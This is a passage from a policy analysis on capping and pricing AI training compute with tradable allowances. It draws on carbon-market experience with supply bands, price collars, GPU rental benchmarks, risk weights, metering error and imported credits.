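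Perino's result is compatible with this one, because an unexpected cut today enlarges the surplus, while an expected future cut shrinks it. The size of the second effect depends on how far ahead firms plan. If they look only two or three years ahead, an announcement about 2040 will hardly affect how many allowances they save.

A government can avoid the problem by cancelling allowances when it closes a plant, which EU law permits. Such cancellations have been rare. The European Commission records about 0.7 million voluntary cancellations by the end of 2025, plus about 0.5 million allowances that Germany chose not to auction. Another solution is to base the band on prices. Announcing a closure lowers today's price, so a price-based band would withdraw allowances, whereas the EU's reserve withdraws fewer.

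A compute authority would face the same problem if it announced in 2030 that it would ban very large training runs from 2033 onward. Laboratories would expect to need fewer allowances and would use their saved allowances sooner. A band based on unused allowances would withdraw fewer or release more as the surplus shrank, and computing would increase in the years before the ban.

### Price collars and quantity collars in the laboratory

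Holt and Shobe (2016) compared the two kinds of band in an experiment reported in *Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices*. Participants ran firms that needed allowances to produce goods. They bought allowances at auction, traded them and could bank them over 30 periods, while supply shrank and demand varied unpredictably. Some groups had no collar, some had a price collar, and some had a quantity collar modelled on the EU's planned reserve, which adjusted auctions according to the number of banked allowances.

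The price collar made allowance prices steadier and trading more efficient, but the quantity collar brought no comparable improvement.

Firms can bank many allowances even when there is no surplus. Suppose supply falls by 1 each period, from 12 allowances to 4 over nine periods, and firms do best by using 8 in every period. They should save 4 allowances in the first period, 3 in the second, 2 in the third and 1 in the fourth. Their savings peak at 10, which is more than they use in a period, but they will need all 10 later. A quantity collar with a limit of 5 would withdraw allowances that firms need later.

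The experiment is stronger evidence about the type of signal than about the EU's thresholds, since a quantity collar with a wider range would have interfered less with sensible saving. But to set a wider range, the designer would have to know in advance how much saving is sensible. That is difficult in a market with a published, shrinking cap, and harder when nobody knows next year's demand.

### Automatic rules and committees

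Some governments let officials decide whether to act once a price condition has been met, as the UK does under its Cost Containment Mechanism. In 2021, the mechanism's first year, the carbon price had to stay above twice its average of the previous two years for three months in a row. The multiple rose to 2.5 in 2022, and from 2023 the price had to stay above three times the average for six months. When the condition is met, the authorities may intervene, for instance by bringing forward allowances from later auctions. The price met the condition in December 2021 and again in January 2022, and both times the authorities decided not to intervene.

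The EU began with a similar rule, Article 29a of its carbon market law. If the price stayed above three times its average of the previous two years for more than six months, the Commission had to call a meeting of national representatives. They could add supply only if they judged that market fundamentals did not explain the increase. In 2023 the EU replaced this judgement with a formula. If the average price over six months exceeds 2.4 times the average of the previous two years, the reserve releases 75 million allowances.

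South Korea gave its allocation committee the widest choice of measures. During the market's first three phases, from 2015 to 2025, the committee could respond to steep price rises, price falls or disorderly trading. It could sell allowances from a reserve, limit how many each firm held, change the limits on borrowing and outside credits, or impose a temporary price floor or ceiling. The government doubled the borrowing limit in 2016 and set temporary minimum prices in 2021.

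A committee, unlike a formula, can distinguish a lasting change in demand from a rumour. But it can also decline to act, as the British authorities did, so it gives little assurance to a firm planning a large investment. Automatic rules can change too. The EU has rewritten its formula several times, and in 2022 the Commission proposed selling allowances from the reserve to raise money, although the final deal used other allowances.

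A trigger that compares the price with its own recent average can also miss a steady rise, whether or not a committee is involved. If a price doubles every year at a steady pace, its six-month average is always about 2.2 times its average over the previous two years. That ratio never reaches the EU's multiple of 2.4, even though the price rises 32-fold in five years. Under such a trigger, allowances could become extremely expensive without the compute authority ever having to respond.

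### A band for compute

A compute authority first has to decide which unused allowances are a surplus. It could start by subtracting metered use from the allowances it has issued, but this would also count allowances being saved for a large training run. A laboratory might collect 300 allowances over several months and use them all within weeks. The authority could let firms register allowances for a planned run and exclude them from the surplus. To discourage false registrations, it would need to set a deadline for firms to use their registered allowances or give them up.

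In a scheme that counts installed chips, as Plan A would, computing does not use up permits, so the surplus would be the permits with no chip in service. Late deliveries from chip factories could increase this surplus, and withdrawing permits in response would leave firms short of permits when the chips arrived.

The band's boundaries should be proportions, such as a number of weeks' use, rather than fixed quantities. The EU's problem is that its cap shrinks faster than its thresholds. Fixed thresholds would cause the opposite problem under Plan A, whose cap quadruples every year. Suppose firms normally hold unused permits equal to 10% of the cap, and the authority starts withdrawing permits when holdings reach 20%. If that threshold were a fixed number of permits, a year later it would equal only 5% of the new cap, and the authority would withdraw permits even when firms held their normal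 10%.

The EU's timetable would be far too slow for compute. If demand quadruples each year, it will grow 2.5-fold between the count and the start of withdrawals eight months later, and tenfold by the time withdrawals end a year after that. If the authority counted at the end of each month and acted during the next, demand would grow by only about 12% in between. Cloud providers' usage records should make a monthly count feasible, with an annual audit to correct it.

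The 2030 scheme shows what the delay could do. Demand in 2030 is half its normal level, and there is no price floor. Firms use 880 of their 1,000 allowances and bank 120. In 2031 demand jumps to twice its normal level and stays there. Suppose firms save only the allowances they cannot use, and the authority has a band with the EU's timetable. The authority withdraws every unused allowance above 20 and releases 100 if fewer than 10 remain.

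| Year | Without a band | With a delayed band |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 880 used at $0 | 880 used at $0 |
| 2031 | 1,120 used at $3.0m | 1,087 used at $3.3m |
| 2032 | 1,000 used at $4.3m | 967 used at $4.7m |

At the end of 2030, the authority counts 120 unused allowances and schedules a withdrawal of 100. It withdraws 33 between September and December 2031, when firms are already paying about $3 million per allowance, and the other 67 by August 2032. Firms have no allowances left by the end of 2031, but the authority does not start releasing more until September 2032. The band therefore makes allowances scarcer and more expensive in both boom years.

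Counting monthly would shorten this delay but not remove it. If firms use their 120 banked allowances evenly over 2031, they still have 90 at the end of March, and a monthly band would keep withdrawing allowances. The price rises as soon as the boom starts, so a band for compute should include a price check that stops withdrawals while the price is above a set limit. With a limit of $2 million, the authority would cancel the withdrawal planned for September 2031. The check makes the band partly a price collar, which Holt and Shobe's results favour anyway.

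A price check would also help when laboratories save allowances because they expect a boom. Their savings look like a surplus, so a simple band would reduce supply just before demand increased. The check prevents that reduction if the expected shortage has already raised the price above the limit.

A large laboratory could also use the band to hurt its competitors. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2019) suggested, in *Climate-conscious consumers and the buy, bank, burn program*, that people worried about the climate buy EU allowances, hold them while the reserve withdraws others, and then cancel them. A laboratory could buy and hold allowances in the same way for profit, without cancelling them. If the count is already above the upper boundary, and each extra unused allowance leads the authority to withhold one more, a laboratory that leaves 60 allowances unused until the count causes 60 to be withheld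 from the next auctions. The laboratory still owns its 60, which are now worth more, while its competitors have fewer to buy. Their loss is permanent if the authority cancels what it withholds. The price check limits this strategy only when allowances are already expensive. At other times the authority would need to limit how many unregistered allowances one firm can hold, much as South Korea's committee can.

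## Setting price bounds for compute

The $2 million price limit in the band's price check needs a rule for changing it over time. Carbon regulators usually raise their price bounds by a set percentage each year. A compute authority could not rely on such a schedule for long, because the cost of computing, the demand for it and the results firms get from each operation all change much faster than their carbon-market equivalents.

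### How fast computing changes

*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) estimated that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chip performance per dollar grows more slowly. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that it doubles about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, so a given amount of capacity gets about 28% cheaper each year.

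Estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, the results a developer gets from a given amount of computing, range from about threefold to sixtyfold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every eight months, an improvement of nearly threefold a year. The sixtyfold estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), is for catch-up, the reduction in the computing a later developer needs to match an existing capability. Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from published methods and from the leaders' models. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller firms.

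### A ceiling fixed in dollars

Suppose a scheme that counts installed chips sets a price ceiling of $15,000 per permit when a chip costs $30,000. A permit can then add at most 50% to the cost of a chip. If the cost of the same capacity falls by 30% a year, it will be $10,290 after three years, and the ceiling will equal 146% of that cost. If the ceiling also rose by 7% a year, like RGGI's new triggers, it would equal 179%.

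Lowering the ceiling as chips get cheaper would keep the surcharge in proportion, but it could make the cap ineffective. In the worked example, the computing that one allowance permits initially costs firms $2 million, and the ceiling is also $2 million. If the cost of computing falls by 30% a year and nothing else changes, firms can afford to pay more for allowances. After three years, the allowance price at normal demand under a plain cap rises from $1.1 million to $2.4 million. The table shows the outcome under three rules for the ceiling, with a cap of 1,000 allowances.

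| Rule | Ceiling after three years | Ceiling as share of computing cost | Allowances used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $2.0m | 292% | 1,079 |
| Rises 7% a year | $2.45m | 357% | 1,000 |
| Falls with the cost of computing | $0.69m | 100% | 1,509 |

Tying the price ceiling to the cost of computing lets firms exceed the cap by half in an ordinary year. If the cap is meant to prevent harm, the ceiling should reflect the harm an extra operation causes, which does not shrink as chips get cheaper and may well grow as algorithms improve.

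The 7% rule does well in the table only because demand there does not grow. If demand also doubles every year, the price under a plain cap reaches $24 million in the third year. With a ceiling of $2.45 million, the authority would have to sell about 1,800 extra allowances, bringing the total to nearly three times the cap.

Better algorithms could move the price in either direction. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, when efficiency triples, firms reach the accuracy they want with less computing, and demand for operations drops so much that the price falls to the floor. In practice, better results may also create new uses and raise demand. An authority that wanted to index its bounds to efficiency would not know beforehand whether to raise or lower them.

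A fixed-size reserve would go out of date, just as a band with fixed thresholds would. If the cap quadruples every year, a reserve of 125 allowances shrinks from 12.5% of the cap to 0.8% in two years.

### Banked allowances that gain power

A carbon allowance covers one ton of emissions whenever a firm uses it, but a compute allowance for 10^24 operations supports a more capable model the longer a laboratory keeps it. If efficiency triples every year, an allowance banked for two years supports nine times the effective compute, meaning the compute that the original algorithms would have needed for the same result. The 120 allowances that firms banked in the weak market of 2030 could produce in 2032 what would have taken 1,080 in 2030, more than the entire 2030 cap. At the sixtyfold catch-up rate, the two-year multiplier is 3,600.

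New allowances gain the same power, so the banked ones still equal 12% of the 2032 cap. But banking moves computing from a year when each operation achieved little to a year when it achieves much more. A regulator worried about capabilities would want to move computing in the other direction.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns that if a regulator delays training runs without slowing research on algorithms, unused improvements build up into a "software overhang", and progress may come in sudden bursts once the regulator approves the runs. A laboratory with a large stock of banked allowances could use them all on such a burst.

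The authority could offset the gain by shrinking banked allowances. With efficiency tripling each year, it would have to cut them by two-thirds annually, so 120 allowances saved in 2030 would count as 40 in 2031 and about 13 in 2032. Firms would then save allowances only if they expected the price to more than triple within a year. This would largely end banking, so the authority would have to rely more on its collar to keep prices steady.

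### Schedules, benchmarks and reviews

If the bounds follow a published schedule, such as inflation plus a set rate, firms know them years ahead and traders cannot manipulate the schedule. But the schedule relies on a forecast, which may be wrong. If the authority lowers its bounds by 30% a year to match expected chip costs, and those costs fall by only 10% a year, then after three years the bounds are less than half their intended share of the cost.

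A benchmark would replace the forecast with a market price, such as the hourly rent of a GPU. Periodic review would let officials reset the bounds after looking at several kinds of evidence. The case for a benchmark depends on whether an authority can trust rental prices, and the market's behaviour in late 2026 gives reason for doubt.

An H100 performing 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, needs about 694,000 hours to use up one allowance. In mid-October an index of transactions put the rent at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the authority set its ceiling at the rent for those 694,000 hours, the ceiling would be $1.90 million using the transaction price and $2.45 million using the advertised rate. The advertised median came from only 36 listings,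 so a few providers could have moved it.

The choice of chip also affects how a price bound moves. In the week to 28 November, the implied rent of Nvidia's B200 rose by 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of the B300, from the same Blackwell generation, fell by 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A ceiling tied to the B200 would therefore have risen that week, while one tied to the B300 would have fallen.

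Rents for long and short contracts also moved differently that month. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, relaying a report by The Information, cites an AI company executive who said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% within weeks. On-demand rents for the B200 fell by only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to Ornn, which tracks compute prices. SpaceX cut its short-term rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, and offered capacity for early 2027 at about $5, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026), which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis. One executive's account and one company's quotes cannot establish how far the whole market fell, but they show how much a benchmark would depend on the contracts it included.

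Averaging would smooth out such swings but add a delay. If rents fall steadily by 30% a year, their average over the past twelve months is about 20% above the current rent.

An indexed ceiling could also loosen the cap at the wrong time. Suppose new chips cut rents by 35% while demand for AI stays normal. The price of an allowance under a plain cap rises from $1.1 million to $1.8 million. With a fixed ceiling of $2 million, the authority sells no extra allowances. A ceiling tied to rents drops to $1.3 million, and the authority has to sell 96 extra allowances. The cap might even cause the drop in rents. If it leaves chips idle, their owners cut rents, the ceiling falls, and the authority has to issue more allowances.

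### Compute futures as a test of the benchmark

Exchanges that want to offer futures on GPU rents also need a trustworthy benchmark, and regulators have been slow to accept the available ones. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) announced one contract on H100 rents and one on B200 rents, each for 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month. CME, a large American exchange operator, planned to start trading on 5 October, pending review by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

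In August the CFTC sought public comment on compute derivatives. CME would not have approval in time for its launch, according to The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that by 29 October the regulator had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch. No approval appears to have followed in November. CME's chief executive has questioned the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

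According to the law firm Baker Botts, an exchange may list a contract only if its settlement price is reliable, public, timely and based on a sufficiently liquid market. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) expresses preliminary doubts on several of these points. Buyers and sellers negotiate most prices privately, terms vary widely among providers and regions, and dominant firms may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market. An authority that based its price ceiling on these prices would face the same problems.

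CME's contracts would use indices compiled by Silicon Data. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the indices track on-demand rental prices at neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and exclude the largest cloud providers. GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, reports that Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, says the indices are not easily manipulated. But DRW has invested in Silicon Data, and Wilson co-founded a sister company that supplies some of the data.

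According to Markets Media's *Compute becomes currency of the AI age*, Ornn says it builds its index only from completed transactions. The exchange operator ICE plans to list futures on that index. Completed transactions are harder to fake than advertised rates, though in a thin market a few real trades can still move the price.

Even an index that isn't manipulated can be a poor match for a particular firm. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that a hedge can fail if its index does not track the capacity a customer actually uses. A firm can decline to buy a futures contract based on a poorly matched index, but it could not opt out of a price ceiling based on one.

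An indexed ceiling would also give large buyers a new reason to manipulate rents. When allowances are selling at a $2 million ceiling, a 5% fall in the benchmark lowers their price by $100,000, saving $30 million for a laboratory that needs 300 of them. If the laboratory or a close partner also rents out chips, it might be able to cause that fall by cutting prices on a small part of its capacity.

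Given this evidence, a compute authority would do better to publish its bounds in dollars and review them at least once a year, consulting several rental measures rather than tying the bounds to a formula. Officials could then distinguish a fall in rents caused by weak demand for AI from one caused by cheaper chips or by the cap itself. However, firms may delay purchases when they expect a review to lower the ceiling, and they will lobby for a lower ceiling. Limiting how far one review can move a bound would reduce both problems, but it would also slow the response to a real change in the market.

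### How risk weights change the cap

Christoph's risk weights make total computing depend on more than the number of allowances. If a unit is the computing that one allowance permits at a weight of 1, then

total computing = allowances ÷ average weight

If the average weight falls from 1 to 0.8, the same 1,000 allowances permit 1,250 units, or 25% more computing.

The average in this formula counts each run in proportion to the computing it uses. A simple average of the laboratories' weights can be misleading. Suppose two laboratories hold 500 allowances each, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 allowances per unit of computing. The weights average 1, which suggests that the laboratories can perform 1,000 units in total, but they can perform 1,000 and 333 units respectively, a third more. Trading could raise the total further, because the safer laboratory can do three times as much computing per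 allowance as its rival and may therefore outbid it.

A price ceiling also protects firms with low weights more than firms with high weights. If the ceiling is $2 million per allowance, a firm with a weight of 0.8 pays at most $1.6 million in allowances for each unit of computing, while a firm with a weight of 1.5 pays up to $3 million. If the authority sells 250 extra allowances at the ceiling, it permits about 313 more units when the buyers have a weight of 0.8, but only about 167 when they have a weight of 1.5.

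If the weights measure danger accurately, the additional computing is acceptable because total risk stays within the limit. In a scheme meant to limit electricity use, it means the cap has failed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits based on risk encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that are ten times less efficient. The group thinks a well-implemented version would be ideal, but warns that risk assessment is subjective, which makes it more vulnerable to government malice or incompetence.

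An authority that wants to hold total compute fixed can rescale the weights every year. If the average weight has fallen to 0.8, it multiplies every weight by 1.25 to bring the average back to 1. A laboratory still gains by being safer than its competitors, but if all of them improve equally, each needs as many allowances as before.

### Metering error and planned overshoot

A cap is only as precise as the measurements behind it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours, classify each workload as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that added audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard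 to evade the rules. The 6% figure is a forecast for a proposed system, so actual errors could be larger.

With a cap of 1,000 allowances, a 6% error is 60 allowances. The table compares this error with other ways computing can exceed the cap in the worked example.

| Cause | Computing above the cap |
|---|---|
| Metering error | 6% |
| Hard ceiling, demand 1.5 times normal | 8% |
| Reserve of 125 allowances, all sold | 12.5% |
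| Hard ceiling, double demand | 25% |
| Average risk weight of 0.8 | 25% |
| Hard ceiling, triple demand | 53% |

In a mild boom, a price ceiling that adds a few per cent to computing use weakens the cap no more than metering errors might. The ceiling matters far more in a strong boom. The two effects can also add up. If firms report 1,250 units of computing under a hard ceiling and actual use is 6% higher, the total is 1,325 units.

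A price ceiling reduces firms' incentive to hide computing. At triple demand, hiding ten allowances' worth saves a firm $74 million under a plain cap, but $20 million under the hard ceiling. The authority also knows how many allowances it sells at the ceiling and receives money for them, whereas firms pay for no allowances to cover computing they don't report.

Dean and Larsen's figure concerns how companies divide their computing among different uses. A scheme that covers all computing would not need to track this division, but auditors would still have to look for hidden chips, which Lifland treats as one of the two main tasks of verification. A scheme limited to high-stakes training would also need to check how computing is used, because a laboratory could record training as exempt work.

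Counting rules can also discourage useful work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for measuring compute without inviting gaming or penalising responsible risk management. Laboratories have a reason to run fewer safety tests if those tests use up allowances, and a reason to describe other work as testing if tests are exempt.

Metering error also limits how narrow an adjustment band can be. The band in the earlier example runs from 10 to 20 unused allowances. A 6% metering error on the 880 allowances used in 2030 is about 53 allowances, so the authority could not tell whether the true surplus was inside the band. It would need a much wider band or better meters.

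### Dearer compute and safety

A higher allowance price leads firms to compute less, but it may also change how safe their models are. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied this with a model of a race. Each developer buys computing at a given price, and uses an amount X_p to improve performance and an amount X_s to improve safety. Performance p and safety s are then

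p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

The variable s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance that it does not. A and B measure the developer's productivity. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize if no disaster occurs, and a disaster can harm everyone.

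When the developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. If a developer multiplies the computing it uses for both safety work and performance by a factor c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ > α/β, the added performance creates more danger than the added safety work removes, so developers become safer when higher prices lead them to buy less computing.

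If α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Consider a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. A price ceiling that lets every developer use 25% more computing, split as before, would lower that chance to about 79% if θ is 1.5 and raise it to about 81% if θ is 0.5. A price ceiling could therefore make AI development either more or less dangerous, and a price floor would have the opposite effect. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does.

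The model leaves out much that would matter in an allowance market. Computing is the only input, developers choose once and simultaneously, and none can enter or leave the race. The prize is also fixed. In a real boom, the expected prize and the allowance price would probably rise together, and a larger prize could lead developers to hurry despite the higher price. The results are patterns found by solving the model numerically at many selected parameter values, and they have not been proved mathematically.

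Risk weights would give developers different prices for computing. In the model, making computing cheaper for a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often reduces overall safety, because the rival cuts corners on safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, since that developer can win without rushing, but the subsidy would have to be far larger than the discount from a weight of 0.8.

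Unlike a risk weight, which depends on what a developer does, these subsidies depend on who the developer is, and that difference may be decisive. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, although the model does not include such a discount.

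## Cheaper credits from other jurisdictions

A compute authority's price floor and ceiling apply only to the allowances it sells. If firms may also surrender cheaper outside credits, they will buy those instead, and the allowance price will fall towards the credit price. This happened in New Zealand's carbon market, where the price dropped by more than 90% in under two years.

### How credits displace allowances

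In the worked example at normal demand, the cap is 8 operations per firm, the floor is 0.005 and an allowance costs 0.0056. Suppose sellers abroad now offer unlimited credits at 0.003. With the credit price in place of the allowance price, each firm performs

x = √(1 / (0.01 + 0.003)) = 8.77

operations, which is 10% more than the cap. At half the normal demand it would perform 6.20, and at double demand 12.40. The scheme has become a fixed fee of 0.003, and foreign sellers determine its level.

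An auction floor cannot prevent this. If the authority refuses to sell allowances below 0.005, firms cover all 8.77 operations with credits and the 8 allowances go unsold. In dollars, with a floor of $1 million and credits at $600,000, the authority loses the $1.1 billion it would have raised from 1,000 allowances, and firms send $658 million abroad for 1,096 credits. If the authority had dropped its floor and sold the allowances at $600,000, firms would have needed only 96 credits, costing $58 million.

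A limit on credits makes the floor work again. If each firm may use at most 0.5 credits, it uses all of them because they cost less than allowances, then buys allowances at 0.005 for its remaining operations. It performs 8.165 operations and covers 7.665 of them with allowances, so 0.335 allowances per firm go unsold.

A charge of 0.002 on each credit also restores the floor, because a credit then costs 0.005 in total. Firms again perform 8.165 operations. But they have no reason to prefer allowances to credits at the same price, so the authority might sell all 8 allowances or none. With a charge of 0.0021, firms would buy all 8 allowances first and add only 0.138 credits.

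| Rule | Market price | Operations per firm | Credits used | Allowances unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credits | 0.0056 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited credits, with floor | 0.003 | 8.77 | 8.77 | 8 |
| At most 0.5 credits, no floor | 0.0038 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| At most 0.5 credits, with floor | 0.005 | 8.165 | 0.5 | 0.335 |
| Charge of 0.002 per credit, with floor | 0.005 | 8.165 | 0.165 or more | Up to 8 |

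Credits also increase the share of allowances that the authority has to auction. A limit of 0.5 credits per firm comes to 62.5 credits in the 2030 market, which raises the minimum it must auction in that year's slump from 280 allowances to about 343.

A credit is genuine if someone abroad actually gave up the computing it represents, and whether worldwide computing exceeds the plan depends on how many credits are genuine. With the limit and the floor together, firms exceed the cap by 0.165 operations and use 0.5 credits. If the authority cancels its unsold allowances, worldwide computing stays within the plan as long as at least a third of the credits are genuine. If it sells those allowances later, every credit has to be genuine.

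### Kyoto credits in the EU

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty signed in 1997, gave developed countries emission quotas for 2008–2012 and created two kinds of project credit. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) issued credits for projects in developing countries, which had no quotas. Joint Implementation (JI) issued them for projects in countries with quotas, and the host country had to cancel one unit of its quota for each credit.

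EU firms surrendered 675 million CDM credits and 383 million JI credits in those five years, out of a permitted total of about 1,400 million, according to I4CE's *Use of Kyoto credits by European installations* (2014). Each credit a firm surrendered freed an allowance that it could sell or save. In a 2012 report, the European Commission called credits "a major driver for the build-up of the surplus".

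Carbon Market Watch's *International offsets undermine European climate goals* (2012), which quotes that report, attributes at least three-quarters of a surplus of up to 2 billion allowances to credits. Firms had surrendered 1,058 million credits by 2012, only about half of 2 billion, so the higher share must refer to a smaller surplus or include credits that firms had yet to use. Even half is a large contribution, and it came despite the scheme's limit on credits. Firms used only about three-quarters of that limit, so it was too loose to help much.

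In November 2012 the Commission proposed delaying the auction of 900 million allowances to reduce the glut, according to EUbusiness' *Options to reform the European carbon market* (2012). That was nearly as many as the credits had displaced.

### New Zealand's unlimited imports

New Zealand's emissions trading scheme accepted Kyoto credits without limit. *A guide to the New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme* (Leining, 2026) explains that the government meant the international market to supply units and set the domestic price. The government relied on the Kyoto quotas, rather than a domestic cap, to limit emissions.

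A New Zealand unit cost about NZ$20 until mid-2011. A worldwide glut of Kyoto credits, which the financial crisis made worse, then lowered the price to NZ$1.45 by February 2013. At the time, firms outside forestry had to surrender only one unit for every two tonnes they emitted, so each tonne cost them about 73 cents.

Ormsby and Kerr (2016), in *The New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme de-link from Kyoto*, compared the daily prices of New Zealand units and CDM credits. The correlation was 0.99 until 9 November 2012, when the government announced that it would not join the next Kyoto period and traders suspected that imports would end. The correlation then fell to −0.59, as New Zealand units rose in price and credits became cheaper. Firms could still surrender credits until 31 May 2015.

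This long notice period let firms profit easily by surrendering cheap credits and saving their New Zealand units for later. Credits made up more than 95% of the units that non-forestry firms surrendered for 2014, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *The New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme Evaluation 2016* (2016). By July 2015, firms had banked about 140 million New Zealand units, more than four times the number surrendered in 2014.

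Forest owners also profited by registering new forests, receiving New Zealand units for the carbon the trees absorbed, and then leaving the scheme, using cheap foreign credits to repay what they owed. Some registered the same forests again and repeated the process until the government stopped it in May 2014.

The government gave several reasons for ending imports. It had lost access to new credits by staying out of the next Kyoto period, it already held more Kyoto units than it needed, and firms were sending money abroad to buy credits. The scheme had helped the government meet its Kyoto target, but the Ministry for the Environment found that forestry was the only sector where the scheme had directly cut emissions between 2008 and 2012.

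The stockpile lasted much longer than the imports. According to Leining, from 2016 to 2025 it was still three to six times the number of units surrendered each year. The government sold nothing at 11 of its 21 quarterly auctions between March 2021 and March 2026. Leining also attributes the weak demand to new forestry units and changes in policy, so the old credits only partly explain it.

A slow exit would be even more harmful for compute. With efficiency tripling every year, an allowance banked for a notice period of two and a half years would support about 16 times as much effective compute by the end. A compute authority that decides to stop accepting credits should therefore stop on the day it announces the decision.

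### What the Kyoto credits certified

Carbon regulators call a reduction additional if it would not have happened without the credit. Buyers have little reason to care whether a credit meets this test, because every credit the regulator accepts counts the same. They choose the cheapest, and a credit for a reduction that would have happened anyway costs almost nothing to produce.

Under JI, the rule that host countries had to cancel part of their quota should have made them careful. But after the Soviet economy collapsed, several Eastern European countries had far more quota than they could use, so they lost nothing by cancelling some of the excess. This excess is usually called "hot air" (Morgan Foundation, 2016). Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Menace* (2012) warned that governments could "launder" surplus quota by exchanging it for credits from projects that were not additional.

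CDM host countries had no quota to cancel, so both the seller and the buyer gained from an exaggerated claim. Carbon Market Watch cited evidence that poor credits would add a net 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2020. The group campaigns against offsets, and its figure exceeds all the credits EU firms had surrendered by 2012, so it should not be read as a measured result.

Governments shared some of the concern. New Zealand banned CDM credits from the destruction of certain industrial gases in December 2011, and a year later extended the ban to similar JI credits and to credits from large hydroelectric dams. One of these gases, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a refrigerant, so a factory could earn more credits by making more refrigerant. Officials did not expect the second ban to affect prices much because firms already had a large supply of units in the country, which suggests that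 quality tests need to be in place before credits arrive.

### Australia's surrender charge

Australia's carbon scheme began with a fixed price in July 2012 and was due to switch to a market price in July 2015. The government planned to enforce a floor of A$15 for the first three years of market pricing through an auction reserve price. Firms could use international credits for up to 50% of what they owed, according to Mondaq.

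The LSE Grantham Institute's *The surrender charge on international units in the Australian ETS* (2012) examines how the government planned to maintain its price floor while accepting cheaper international credits. A firm surrendering a credit that cost less than the floor would pay the difference as a surrender charge. With a floor of A$15, the charge on a credit costing A$5 would be A$10.

To set such a charge, the government has to know the price of a credit. If it bases the charge on an average price of A$5, a firm that bought credits for A$2 pays only A$12 in total, which is below the floor. If it lets each firm declare what it paid, firms have a reason to overstate the price. Compute credits would probably have the same problem, since firms negotiate many computing deals privately.

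On 28 August 2012 the government dropped the A$15 floor. It also cut the limit on Kyoto credits from 50% to 12.5% of a firm's liability and decided to let firms use EU allowances for up to half of it, as InvestSMART's *Combet's carbon tax game-changer* reported. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest no. 37 2012–13* describes the change as a political compromise. Firms would pay less than under the floor, while the tighter limit on the cheapest units would keep prices from falling too far.

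The new limit was a weaker safeguard. *Australia and EU carbon schemes to be linked* gives a price of €7.80 for December 2012 EU allowances, which was a little under A$10 at the time. Unless the EU price rose, Australian firms could have met half of their obligations at about two-thirds of the abandoned floor price. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, so neither the surrender charge nor the limit ever took effect.

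### Why accept credits at all

Cheap credits can be good policy if they are genuine, because a reduction abroad may cost much less than one at home. CDC Climate Research's *Use of Kyoto credits by European industrial installations* (2014), the full version of the I4CE study, estimates that credits saved European industry between €4 billion and €20 billion in 2008–2012, or roughly €4 to €19 per credit. Credits that were not genuine let firms emit more without a matching reduction abroad, so the benefit to society was smaller than these savings.

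Credits can also bring in countries that would not otherwise take part. Ormsby and Kerr cite an estimate that about 65% of the money needed for the cheapest route to a climate target would have to be spent on projects in developing countries, which may be unable or unwilling to pay for them. A compute authority could similarly pay countries outside its scheme to restrain their computing and ask them to admit inspectors in return. The inspections could be worth having even if the first credits were of doubtful quality.

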